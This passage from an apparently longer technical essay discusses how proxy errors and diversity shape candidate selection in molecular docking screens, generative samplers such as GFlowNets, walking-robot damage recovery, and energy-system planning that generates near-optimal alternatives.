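Neither group consisted of near-copies, because the chemists had already clustered the docking list by structure and kept the best-scoring member of each cluster. An earlier campaign on AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics, went further and chose molecules that all had different scaffolds. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes similar steps for the dopamine D2 receptor, where chemists clustered the 100,000 top-scoring molecules, inspected the best of each cluster, and selected 31 from the 1,000 leading clusters. Choosing diverse molecules is standard practice, but neither the D4 nor the AmpC campaign made a second batch from the unclustered list, so we can't tell from them how many hits clustering gained or lost.

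### Do similar molecules fail together?

The AmpC campaign gives indirect evidence on this. The chemists docked 99 million molecules and chose 51, of which the supplier made 44. Five inhibited the enzyme, a hit rate of 11%. The chemists then ordered 90 more molecules from the library that resembled one of the five hits and also had good docking scores. More than half of these were active, and the best relative of each hit was 3 to 17 times as potent as the hit.

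The docking program had given good scores to both the relatives and the original 44, so the score can't explain most of the jump from 11% to over 50%. Molecules with similar structures evidently tend to succeed or fail together. If each member of a family has a 0.11 probability of being active, rising to 0.5 when another member is known to be active, the correlation between two members' outcomes is (0.5 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.44. This figure is rough because it rests on five hits and the chemists chose the relatives with some care.

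In the family model described earlier, suppose that 23% of families are sound and that half the molecules in a sound family are active. A single molecule then has an 11% chance of being active, and a relative of a known hit has a 50% chance, as in the campaign. Ten molecules from one untested family would include at least one hit 23% of the time, while one molecule from each of ten families would do so 70% of the time. The correlation within families therefore favors a varied first batch, to find a hit, and a second batch drawn from that hit's family.

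Chemical similarity therefore seems to be a useful distance measure for docking, although edit distance between schedules may not have been a useful one for scheduling. But chemical similarity can miss differences that affect what a molecule does. In the D4 campaign, the chemists made four versions of one molecule that differed only in the three-dimensional arrangement at some of its atoms. Three of them favoured one of two signalling routes in the cell, and the fourth favoured the other, though all four would be near-copies by most similarity measures.

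The proxy also has to score the candidates before the search selects for diversity, as in step 3 of the procedure, unless the search can return to a cluster it first passed over. The D4 chemists tried the reverse order on their finished campaign because docking only one representative per cluster cut computing time by a factor of 22. They chose the representatives by simple properties such as molecular weight. The top 3,000 of the full docking list had included 47 confirmed hits. The representatives that replaced them ranked on average more than a million places lower, and only two of the active scaffolds remained. Whether a cluster looks promising depends on its best member, and nobody knows which member that is before scoring them all.

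*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that uses chemical distance to choose which molecules to dock, instead of docking a whole library. In tests on libraries already docked in full, ChemSTEP recovered up to 92% of the high-scoring molecules.

### Larger libraries

Between 2019 and 2025, the libraries available for docking grew from about a hundred million molecules to more than ten billion. Searching a larger library finds better scores but also more proxy errors. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), Liu, Mailhot and colleagues examined which effect is stronger. They docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, tested 1,521 of them, and compared the results with the earlier campaign, in which chemists had tested 44 molecules out of 99 million.

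The hit rate doubled, and the hits were more potent and came from more scaffolds. About 35 times as many tests yielded 50 times as many inhibitors. Hit rate and potency both improved steadily with docking score, with no sign of the plateau seen with D4. For AmpC, passing over a high-scoring molecule for the sake of variety therefore lowers the expected hit rate and potency.

The doubling is uncertain. Five hits in 44 tests are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%, so the earlier campaign may have been unlucky. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results and found that the hit rate stabilized only when a sample contained several hundred molecules, as expected from counting statistics. If the true hit rate is 20%, the measured rate will usually fall between 8% and 32% in a campaign of 44 tests, and between 16% and 24% in one of 400. A team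 that can run only a few dozen tests may well find a good molecule, but it can't learn much about how good its proxy is or reliably compare docking methods.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and led to ligands (molecules that bind the receptor) active at nanomolar concentrations, while none of the docking hits from the smaller library measurably affected the receptor's function. A caveat in the paper is that the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. The early AmpC campaign had the same weakness.

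Larger searches seem to have helped so far, but the highest-ranked molecules may get worse as the rest of the list improves. According to *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (2022), docking scores improve in proportion to the logarithm of library size, but the number of rare molecules that score well because of some flaw in the scoring also grows. The flaws differ between proteins, though chemists can expect some for every protein.

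Suppose one molecule in ten million triggers a flaw in the scoring and gets a score that no real binder can match. A library of 100 million contains about ten such artefacts, so a chemist who tests the top 100 wastes about ten tests. A library of 1.7 billion contains about 170, and all 100 tests go to artefacts. The proxy's average accuracy is the same in both cases. This is the heavy-tailed case described earlier, and moving some checks further down the list solves it. Clustering also helps if the artefacts resemble one another, because hundreds of them then reduce to a few representatives, but it doesn't help if each has a different scaffold.

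Chemists can also rescore the top of the list with a second method that works on different principles. In retrospective tests on nine proteins, rescoring lowered the ranks of high-ranking molecules that did not bind and left true binders mostly where they were. The second method can be slow, because it only has to score the few molecules that passed the first.

A newer proxy is not necessarily better. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* examines 1,293 high-ranking molecules that chemists had tested against AmpC, of which 247 were inhibitors. The docking score ranked a randomly chosen inhibitor above a randomly chosen inactive molecule 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2, a neural network that predicts binding strength, and 60.5% for a confidence score from AlphaFold 3, a network that predicts the structures of proteins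 and the molecules bound to them. This test put docking at a disadvantage, because all the molecules already had good docking scores. The earlier version of the study, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, reports that docking and Boltz-2 were level at about 71% on the D4 molecules, which came from a wide range of ranks.

### Designed proteins

Protein engineers now use generative models to design binders, which are new proteins that attach to a chosen protein. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported using its Chai-2 model to design up to 20 antibodies or antibody fragments for each of 52 proteins, then testing them in a single round. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the proteins got at least one binder.

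These two figures suggest a large shared error. If each design had an independent 16% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would fail completely only 3% of the time and a batch of ten 17% of the time, but half of the batches failed. The model evidently does well on some proteins and badly on others, and its designs for a difficult protein tend to fail together. After such a failure, another 20 designs from the same model will probably fail too. A different model or a different site on the protein might do better, unless the protein is just hard to bind.

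### Sampling molecules with a GFlowNet

Docking can only rank molecules that are already in a library. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the GFlowNet partly to generate new molecules. This is the sampler used for the compiler schedules in the previous section. They argued that a batch should cover many kinds of high-scoring molecule because an assay is only a cheap stand-in for a clinical trial, and docking is only a stand-in for an assay.

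Their sampler builds a molecule by attaching one ready-made fragment at a time. Up to 10¹⁶ molecules are possible, and each step offers 100 to 2,000 choices. The reward came from a neural network trained on 300,000 molecules to predict docking scores for soluble epoxide hydrolase, a human enzyme. They rescaled the scores so that most lay between 0 and 10.

They compared the GFlowNet with three other methods:

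- MARS is a Markov chain method that changes molecules a little at a time.
- PPO is the reward-maximising method that also appeared in the schedule experiment.
- The third method searched a learned map of molecules with Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to pick each next candidate. It was so slow that it produced only about 1,000 molecules in the time available, while the others could generate up to a million.

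In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with predicted scores above 8, only 39 of which were in the training data. It found more than 1,500 different scaffolds above that score, while MARS found fewer than 100. Among the top 1,000 molecules from each method, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means identical structural features.

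All these scores come from the neural network, and nobody made the molecules to test them. Some of the scores are probably wrong. The network's mean squared error on test molecules was 0.6, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.8. Only 233 of its training molecules scored above 8, so much of the GFlowNet's search was in a region where the network had few training examples. Some of the 1,500 families may be included only because the network scored their molecules too high.

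A second experiment by Bengio and colleagues came closer to checking candidates on the true target. They trained the network on 2,000 docked molecules, had each method propose 200 more, docked those with the docking program, retrained the network and repeated the cycle. The GFlowNet's best molecules had better docking scores than those from MARS or from random choice, and they were more varied. PPO has no result because its training failed. Docking scores are more reliable than a network's predictions of them, but they are still two or three steps removed from a drug's effect in a patient. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the GFlowNet had already found high-scoring molecules faster than MARS in the first experiment.

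### Too many mediocre candidates

Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators* that reward-proportional sampling diversifies too much. The criticism comes partly from within the field, since one of the researchers, Nikolay Malkin, helped develop the trajectory balance method used to train GFlowNets.

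In their example, a sampler builds a sequence one letter at a time and has just reached the best possible sequence. It can stop there or add more letters and make the sequence worse. A reward-proportional sampler chooses between these options in proportion to the reward for stopping and the total reward of every longer sequence that starts the same way. The number of longer sequences grows exponentially with the number of letters that can still be added, so their total reward can exceed that of the best sequence even if each one's reward is low.

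Suppose the sequence is a peptide, a short chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, with room for up to five more amino acids. There are about 3.4 million ways to extend it. If each extension has a thousandth of the best peptide's reward, their combined reward is about 3,400 times that of the best peptide, and the sampler stops in the right place 0.03% of the time.

GFlowNet researchers usually address this by raising the reward to a power. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and Jain and colleagues used it to trade diversity for higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent by lowering the temperature in their schedules. In the peptide example, squaring the reward raises the chance of stopping to 23%, and cubing it raises the chance to 99.7%. But the right exponent depends on the size of the space. With room for 50 more amino acids, the exponent must be about 22 just to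 bring the chance to 50%. Jiralerspong and colleagues accept that raising the exponent is the standard remedy and say that it can be combined with their own.

Mediocre candidates also do less harm if they can be filtered out before laboratory testing. If the proxy is quick to compute, a chemist can draw a million molecules, discard all but the best-scoring thousand, and choose a varied batch from those to test. The mediocre draws then waste computing time but no laboratory tests. This stops working when good candidates are so rare that a million draws contain only a handful or none, as can easily happen with long proteins.

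The second part of the objection is about protection against proxy error. Training a GFlowNet that builds sequences one letter at a time is equivalent to entropy regularization, which means maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. Training with this bonus is equivalent to playing against an opponent who picks the most harmful proxy errors from a fixed set. The sampler is robust to the errors in that set, so Jiralerspong and colleagues worked out what the set contains.

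Take two molecules with equal proxy scores, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which their true rewards exceed those scores. With the strength of the bonus set to one, entropy regularization protects against the errors that satisfy

e^(−δ₁) + e^(−δ₂) ≤ 1.

Each term must be less than one, so both δ₁ and δ₂ must be positive. The set contains only cases where both molecules are better than the proxy predicts, and excludes even the case where the proxy is exactly right. A chemist worries about the opposite error. An alternative called mellowmax replaces the sum with an average:

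½ × (e^(−δ₁) + e^(−δ₂)) ≤ 1.

This set includes a perfect proxy and cases where one molecule is worse than expected, provided the other is better than expected. For instance, if the first is worse by 0.5, the second must be better by at least 1.05. It excludes cases where both are worse than expected.

The contrast is less damaging than it looks for a single choice. The first set of errors is the second with 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) added to each, and adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which molecule to prefer, so both rules sample the two molecules in exactly the same way. The rules differ when some candidates take more steps to build than others. Entropy regularization in effect adds a bonus at each step that grows with the number of options, up to about 3.0 for a choice among 20 amino acids. Long sequences therefore get a larger total bonus than short ones,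 which is another form of the stopping problem.

Jiralerspong and colleagues' remedy, trajectory general mellowmax (TGM), combines the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy that already favours the most valuable options. A parameter q between 0 and 1 controls the mix. An option with estimated value Q gets a probability proportional to e^((ω + qα)Q), where ω sets how strongly sampling favours high values overall and α sets how strongly the reference policy favours them. Raising q or α concentrates sampling on options with high estimated values.

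The first test of TGM used all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, with measured binding to a human protein as the reward. At an exponent of 4, an ideal GFlowNet mostly drew sequences slightly better than average, while an ideal TGM sampler mostly drew sequences with rewards above 0.8. The GFlowNet needed an exponent of 16 to match the TGM sampler. On an artificial task with 2¹²⁰ possible strings and known best answers, TGM with q above zero found more of those answers and got closer to them than the best GFlowNet run.

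In three larger tasks, the reward was the prediction of a neural network trained on laboratory data. The tasks were to design a stretch of messenger RNA 50 nucleotides long, an antimicrobial peptide of 14 to 60 amino acids, and a variant of green fluorescent protein, which has 237 amino acids. Each method generated 100,000 sequences during training, and its score was the average predicted reward of its best sequences that differed from one another by at least a minimum distance. TGM matched or beat the GFlowNet on all three tasks. On the fluorescent protein, it scored nearly twice as high as the GFlowNet, though its results varied more between runs.

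The stopping problem can't explain that last result, because every sequence in the task has the same length and the same number of options at each step. The gain more likely comes from TGM's stronger preference for high-value options, or from easier training. The peptide task is the only one of the three where length varies, and even PPO did about as well there as the other two methods.

None of these experiments tests robustness to proxy error. The DNA and string tasks gave the samplers the true reward, so there was no proxy error. In the other three, Jiralerspong and colleagues measured success with the same networks that supplied the reward, and they say that designing working DNA or proteins was outside their aims. The fluorescent protein task is worrying because in *Janus*, which uses the same example, measured fluorescence fell as a search pushed proxy scores far beyond the training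 data. A sampler that doubles the predicted score may have found much brighter proteins, or it may have gone further into the region where the predictor fails. A few dozen laboratory tests would help show which happened.

A trained GFlowNet can diversify too little, as in the two-region test in the previous section. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen on a chain of about 100 positions with a large reward at each end and small rewards in between. The sampler learned to stop at the near end, which made it even less likely to reach the far end, and it found the second large reward only after about 190,000 attempts. A chemist whose batch looks too uniform may therefore have an undertrained model, and changing the exponent would not fix that.

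How strongly a sampler should favour high scores depends on how the hit rate changes near the top of the ranking. For AmpC, the hit rate was still rising at the best scores, so a sampler that favoured them more strongly should find more inhibitors. For the D4 receptor, the hit rate stopped rising at about −65, so favouring scores as extreme as −75 would have reduced variety without producing more hits. The D4 chemists could see this only because they had also tested some molecules that they expected to fail.

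## Walking robots that try gaits found in simulation

Engineers often use a simulator to search for a walking robot's gait, which is a repeating pattern of leg movements. The simulated speed is the proxy, the real speed is the target, and a check is a short trial on the robot. Because a trial takes only a few seconds, the robot can use each result to choose the next gait. A bad trial can do more harm than a failed assay, though, because it can damage the robot rather than just waste a sample.

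### The reality gap

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot whose gaits depend on only two numbers. They ran ten searches for the best gait in simulation. On average, the gaits they found covered 1,294 mm in ten seconds in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and gaits that keep a robot off balance magnify small errors.

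Only two numbers varied between gaits, so 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator were enough to map the whole search space. The simulator's map had four main peaks, and the robot's had one. The maps agreed on part of one peak, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, but other gaits that scored just as highly in the simulator did badly on the robot.

The ten winners' real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, larger than their mean. Since distances can't be negative, at least one winner must have covered about 800 mm. Trying all ten and keeping the best would have given roughly twice the average distance. Mouret and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison.

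### Learning where the simulator is accurate

Their own method, the transferability approach, uses about ten trials to learn where to trust the simulator. After each trial, it records how far the robot's real path departed from the simulated one. It estimates this discrepancy for untried gaits by averaging the trial results, giving more weight to similar gaits. Similarity depends on three simulated features: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. At regular intervals during the search, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the others under consideration. The search favours gaits with both a long simulated distance and a small predicted discrepancy.

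In terms of U = V + X, the method learns the size of the error X instead of the true value V. Mouret and colleagues argue that X is easier to learn. Predicting the real distance from ten trials would mean learning the physics of walking, but a simple rule may be enough to predict when the simulator fails. For example, the simulator may be wrong about every gait above a certain frequency.

The resulting gaits walked almost as far in reality as in simulation, 1.09 m compared with 1.19 m, according to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013). The approach beat both an optimizer that used 20 trials on the robot without a simulator and fine-tuning the simulator's winner on the robot. But it fell short of the best possible distance, which was about 1.5 m in both simulation and reality. The approach avoids every gait whose performance the simulator predicts inaccurately, including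 any that work better than predicted.

### A map of thousands of gaits

If a robot loses a leg, a simulator of the intact robot mispredicts every gait that relies on that leg. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, stored thousands of different gaits before any damage occurred. *From exploration to control* (2019) describes the same idea for robots that handle objects, as an alternative to improving the simulator. The approach assumes that some good gaits for the intact robot still work after damage. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, note that this is often true for robots with many legs or joints, because they can do the same task in several ways.

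Cully and colleagues used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and gaits defined by 36 parameters. They built the collection with an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

1. Simulate 400 random gaits and record the speed of each, along with the share of time that each leg touches the ground.
2. Round each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five values each give a grid of 15,625 cells. Keep only the fastest gait in each cell.
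3. Pick a stored gait at random, change some of its parameters at random, and simulate the result.
4. Store the new gait if its cell is empty or holds a slower one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the simulator has run 40 million gaits.

Building one map took two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. After 20 million simulations, random sampling had filled about 8,600 cells with gaits averaging 0.06 m/s, while MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 with gaits averaging 0.22 m/s. The fastest gait reached 0.40 m/s with MAP-Elites and 0.21 m/s with random sampling. A small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another.

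The map has no margin m, so a gait stays in it if it is the fastest of its type, even if it is half as fast as the best gait overall. This is useful when the damage is unknown, because the best gait for five legs may be a slow one for six. When the robot lost its middle left leg, some of the gaits that were still fast were those that had used this leg least.

### How one trial changes other predictions

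After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest simulated speed and uses the result to correct its predictions for similar gaits. The corrections come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points have correlated values. After one trial of gait c, the new prediction for another gait x is, apart from a tiny allowance for measurement noise,

P(x) + k(x, c) × (T(c) − P(c)).

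P is the simulated speed and T is the measured speed. The factor k(x, c) is the assumed correlation between the simulator's errors on the two gaits. It equals 1 for identical gaits and falls toward 0 as their patterns of ground contact diverge, whereas the earlier model of shared errors used the same correlation r for every pair of candidates. After several trials, the model combines all the observed errors and allows for overlap between similar trials.

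Suppose the simulator predicts 0.40 m/s for the fastest gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10 m/s. With the settings used for the six-legged robot, the predictions for three other gaits would change as follows.

| Gait | Distance from the tried gait | Assumed correlation | Prediction before (m/s) | Prediction after (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
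| D | 1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

(A distance of 0.25 could mean that one leg spends a quarter more of the time on the ground.)

The robot would try D next, although D had the lowest prediction before the first trial. If it followed a fixed list in order of simulated speed, it would try B, which probably fails for the same reason as the first gait. The method also adds a small bonus for uncertain predictions, which favours unexplored parts of the map. It stops once a measured speed reaches 90% of the highest prediction in the map, or after 20 trials.

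The designers have to choose how quickly the assumed correlation falls with distance. If it falls too fast, the robot has to try many near-copies, and in simulated tests it rarely finished within 20 trials. If it falls too slowly, one bad trial can rule out gaits that would have worked. Going from the narrowest to the widest setting lowered the median final speed from 0.25 to 0.22 m/s but reduced the number of trials.

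### Results on physical robots

Cully and colleagues tested the real robot in six conditions. They built eight maps and ran the procedure five times with each map in each condition, for a total of 240 runs. They used a standard hand-designed gait for six legs as the baseline.

| Condition | Reference gait (m/s) | Median speed after trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
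| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials and 24 seconds. Across the four types of unrepaired damage, the medians were 8 trials and 66 seconds. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials.

The reference gait is a weak comparison for the damaged robot because it depends on all six legs. Proxy-only selection would be a better comparison, and the first trial of every run provides it by testing the gait that scored highest in simulation. Even on the undamaged robot, nearly every run needed at least two trials, so that gait seldom met the stopping rule.

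The procedure also worked on a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. With 12 of 14 types of damage, the arm reached the bin in every run. With the other two, it did so in 60% and 80% of runs, because the map contained no suitable posture. The map kept only one posture for each final position of the gripper, so it left out others that reached the same position using different joints and might still have worked after a joint broke.

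The choice of distance measure mattered less for walking. In simulated tests, Cully and colleagues replaced ground contact with ten other descriptions of the gait, such as energy use or body tilt, and with random mixtures of features. After 17 trials, all the median speeds were within 17% of the original. Even the random mixtures described how the robot moved, so they probably separated gaits that relied on different legs.

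### What learning from each trial adds

Cully and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They did this in simulation, because the full set of comparisons would have taken months and repeatedly broken the real robot. The table gives median speeds over 480 runs per method, with one leg missing in each run.

| Method | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
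|---|---|---|
| Map, simulated speeds and updating | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map and updating, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Standard Bayesian optimization over all 36 parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Bayesian optimization without a map found no working gait in 17 trials, so most of the benefit came from the map. Random picks from the map, which are in effect a fixed, varied list, needed 150 trials to reach the speed that the full method reached in 17. But the full method also uses the simulated speeds, so learning from trials doesn't explain the whole difference. Without those speeds, learning did no better than random picks, because 17 results alone are too few to learn a six-dimensional map. A fixed list of the fastest simulated gaits from different parts of the map would be a more direct comparison, but Cully and colleagues did not test one.

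*Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of learning. It simulated soft robots with a fifth of their actuators stuck, used no stored gaits, and gave each method nine trials. One method fixed all nine in advance, spread evenly over the possible gaits. Another fixed three and chose the remaining six with a Gaussian process. The second method did better on 61 of 75 robot bodies. On average, its reward was 0.26 higher than the first method's and 0.51 higher than that of the damaged robot's original gait.

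The learning method may have had an advantage over the evenly spread trials because it started near the original gait. But two other search methods also started there and each trailed it by 0.23, so the starting point probably explains little of the difference. A rival Gaussian-process method that started from three spread-out trials had no clear disadvantage.

### Policies trained to differ

A short fixed list can still be useful when there is time for only a few trials. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained one with a method called SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning). One network learns five policies, or ways of acting, and a code z from 1 to 5 selects which to use. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the code from the states the robot passes through. At each step, the policy receives the reward

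r + α × (log q(z|s) − log p(z)) if its total return is at least R\* − ε, and r otherwise.

Here r is the ordinary task reward, s is the current state, and q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct code. Each code is equally likely, so p(z) = 1/5. R\* is the best known return, ε is the margin, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is α × log 5, or about 1.6α, when q(z|s) is 1, and falls to zero when q(z|s) is 1/5, the level of random guessing. Policies earn this bonus for being different only while they are near-optimal. In a changed environment, the robot runs each policy once and keeps the one with the highest return.

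Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of training prepares for a changed environment under two conditions. The best policy for the new environment must have a return within ε of the best in the original one, and it must lead to the same sequence of states in both. Suppose the shortest path through a forest takes 100 steps, another takes 105, and a tree falls across the first. If ε allows five extra steps, the second path meets both conditions, because it was nearly as good before and the tree doesn't affect it. If the only open path takes 150 steps, it falls outside ε, and training may never have produced a policy that follows it. The proof also requires at least as many codes as there are near-optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that five policies are enough for a realistic task.

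The experiments used three simulated robots, called the half-cheetah, the walker and the hopper. After training, Kumar and colleagues added an obstacle, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. They also trained five policies without the diversity bonus and gave them the same five trials, which separates the effect of diversity from the effect of extra attempts. SMERL matched or beat these policies in all nine combinations of robot and change. A version that applied the bonus regardless of return did better than SMERL on the walker with failed motors. Under the largest changes, every method failed most tasks.

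The returns of individual policies from one training run show when it helped to try all five.

| Robot and strength of push | Return of the policy that was best in training | Best return among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 300 | −424 | −223 |
| Half-cheetah, 500 | −670 | −284 |
| Half-cheetah, 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |
| Walker, 50 | 788 | 788 |
| Walker, 90 | 35 | 122 |
| Hopper, 50 | 668 | 668 |
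| Hopper, 90 | 191 | 635 |

(Higher is better. Without a push, the best policies scored −72, 894 and 664 on the three robots.)

At a push strength of 500, the best policy for the half-cheetah was the one that had scored worst in training. The extra trials helped most when the push made some policies fail and left others working. They helped little for the half-cheetah at 900, where all five policies did badly. When the half-cheetah faced obstacles, the policy that was best in training stayed best at every obstacle height, so trying the other four didn't help.

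### Trials that mislead or do damage

A short trial is an imperfect proxy for long-term walking because a gait that starts well may soon fail. If nobody is there to return the robot to its starting position, each trial also begins wherever the last one ended. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied both problems on a simulated six-legged robot. The method learns in advance how gait quality changes over many repetitions on damaged robots, then uses trials of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds to choose among 24 gaits.

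Kim compared the new method with a simpler one inspired by Cully and colleagues. Over 108 tasks, the new method's final walking quality was 0.106 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rate of very poor results was 28 percentage points lower. Compared with keeping the original gait, it improved quality by only 0.086 and reduced very poor results by 18 points, so the simpler method did slightly worse than not adapting at all. Checking candidate gaits can make things worse if the trials are misleading or leave the robot in a bad state.

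The comparison favours the new method because it had learned from simulated damage of the same three types, while the simpler one had learned only from the intact robot. Cully and colleagues also add a bonus for uncertainty so that the robot learns about unfamiliar gaits, whereas Kim subtracts a penalty so that the robot avoids them. In Kim's development tests, this penalty had the clearest benefit of any part of the method.

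Trials can also break the robot. *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) examined this risk with a simulated iCub, a fragile humanoid robot that costs about €250,000. The damaged robot had to learn to crawl in 30 trials. A trial counted as unsafe if contact forces exceeded a threshold. With the method of Cully and colleagues, a median of about 29 of the 30 trials were unsafe.

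Papaspyros and colleagues added simulated contact force to the map and trained a second Gaussian process to predict it on the damaged robot. Their method scores each gait by

(expected improvement in speed) × (probability that the gait is safe).

Each gait's score is its expected improvement in speed multiplied by its probability of being safe. A gait with an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s and a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.02, while one with 0.05 m/s and a 90% chance scores 0.045. Scoring gaits this way reduced the median number of unsafe trials to below 10 for three types of damage and to 14 for the fourth. The safe gaits found were also faster, though for one type of damage the difference was not statistically significant. But the formula lowers the scores of risky gaits without ruling them out. If the first gait offered an improvement of 0.30 m/s, it would score 0.06, and the robot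 would try it despite an 80% chance that it is unsafe.

Even a small risk per trial limits how many trials are worth running. If each trial has a 5% chance of breaking the robot, the robot survives three trials with probability 0.86 and eight with probability 0.66. A faster robot loses more if it breaks, so it should try another gait only for a larger expected gain. A robot that already walks at 0.20 m/s needs an expected gain of more than about 0.01 m/s, while at 0.04 m/s a gain of 0.002 m/s is enough.

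A gait that is safe in the open may drive the robot into a wall. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues therefore planned each movement around known obstacles and allowed for uncertainty about where the damaged robot would end up. In their tests, a real six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to walk while carrying out its task, and nobody had to reset it between trials.

Designers can also screen the final choice for harm, but this doesn't make the trials themselves safe. Zhang tested a rule that accepts a new gait only if it deforms the soft robot's body no more than the damaged robot's original gait does. The rule kept 48.7% of the average improvement, but the robot had already run all nine trials, including the ones that strained it more.

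## Energy plans whose true target cannot be measured in advance

Planners of a country's electricity system usually rely on a model that finds the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines. The computed cost is the proxy, and the target is how well the finished system serves the people who live with it. A country builds one electricity system over several decades, so nobody can check a shortlist of plans on the target the way a damaged robot can try several gaits from its repertoire within a minute. Energy modellers still generate varied near-optimal plans, and people choose among them by judgement.

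In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) list several parts of the true target that most cost models leave out, including public acceptance of wind turbines and power lines, conflicts over land, and inequality between regions. A plan that costs slightly more may do better on all of these.

### Modelling to generate alternatives

Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), the method of searching for such plans, comes from public-sector planning. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that the best plan may look inferior in the model. Suppose plan A costs €5.0 billion and emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while plan B costs €5.2 billion and emits 11 million. Even an analysis that considers both cost and emissions would discard B, because it is worse on both. But B may be the better plan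 if A needs a power line through a national park and B does not. Brill concluded that planners should use optimization to generate alternatives and to help people evaluate them.

In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) turned this into a procedure called hop-skip-jump and illustrated it with land-use planning. Chang, Brill and Hopkins compared several versions on the design of a wastewater system, looking for plans that were "good and different". Joseph DeCarolis proposed the method for energy systems in 2011, and DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2016) applied it to American electricity and cars in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*.

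Let x list how much a plan uses each technology, C(x) be its cost, and X be the set of plans that satisfy the model's constraints, such as meeting demand. The planner first finds the lowest possible cost, C\*, and then solves a second problem:

minimise Σ xₖ over all technologies k in K, subject to C(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × C\* and x in X.

K contains every technology that appeared in the earlier plans, and ε is the cost margin, the fraction by which a plan may exceed the lowest cost. Each step therefore looks for a plan as different as possible from the earlier ones within that margin. The planner then adds any new technologies to K and repeats the step until the plans stop changing much.

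Suppose a region needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Onshore wind costs €50 million per TWh and offshore wind costs €60 million. The cheapest plan is entirely onshore and costs €5.0 billion. With ε = 10%, the planner may spend €5.5 billion. K contains only onshore wind, so the second search minimises onshore generation. Each TWh moved offshore adds €10 million, so the extra €500 million pays for moving 50 TWh, and the new plan is half onshore and half offshore. In the next round K contains both technologies, but their combined output is 100 TWh in every plan, so there is nothing left to minimise and the procedure stops.

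In this example, if offshore wind costs a fraction g more than onshore wind, a cost margin of ε allows offshore wind to supply a share of up to ε/g. Here g is 20%, so a 10% margin allows offshore wind to supply up to half. If offshore wind cost €51 million per TWh, g would be 2%, and a 2% margin would allow any mix of the two. The cheapest plan would still be entirely onshore, because of a cost difference much smaller than the likely error in a cost estimate for decades ahead.

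### A renewable Europe within 10% of the lowest cost

Neumann and Brown applied the method to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system, which covered 100 regions over a year in two-hour steps. The cheapest design cost €246 billion a year and got 79% of its electricity from wind and 16% from solar panels.

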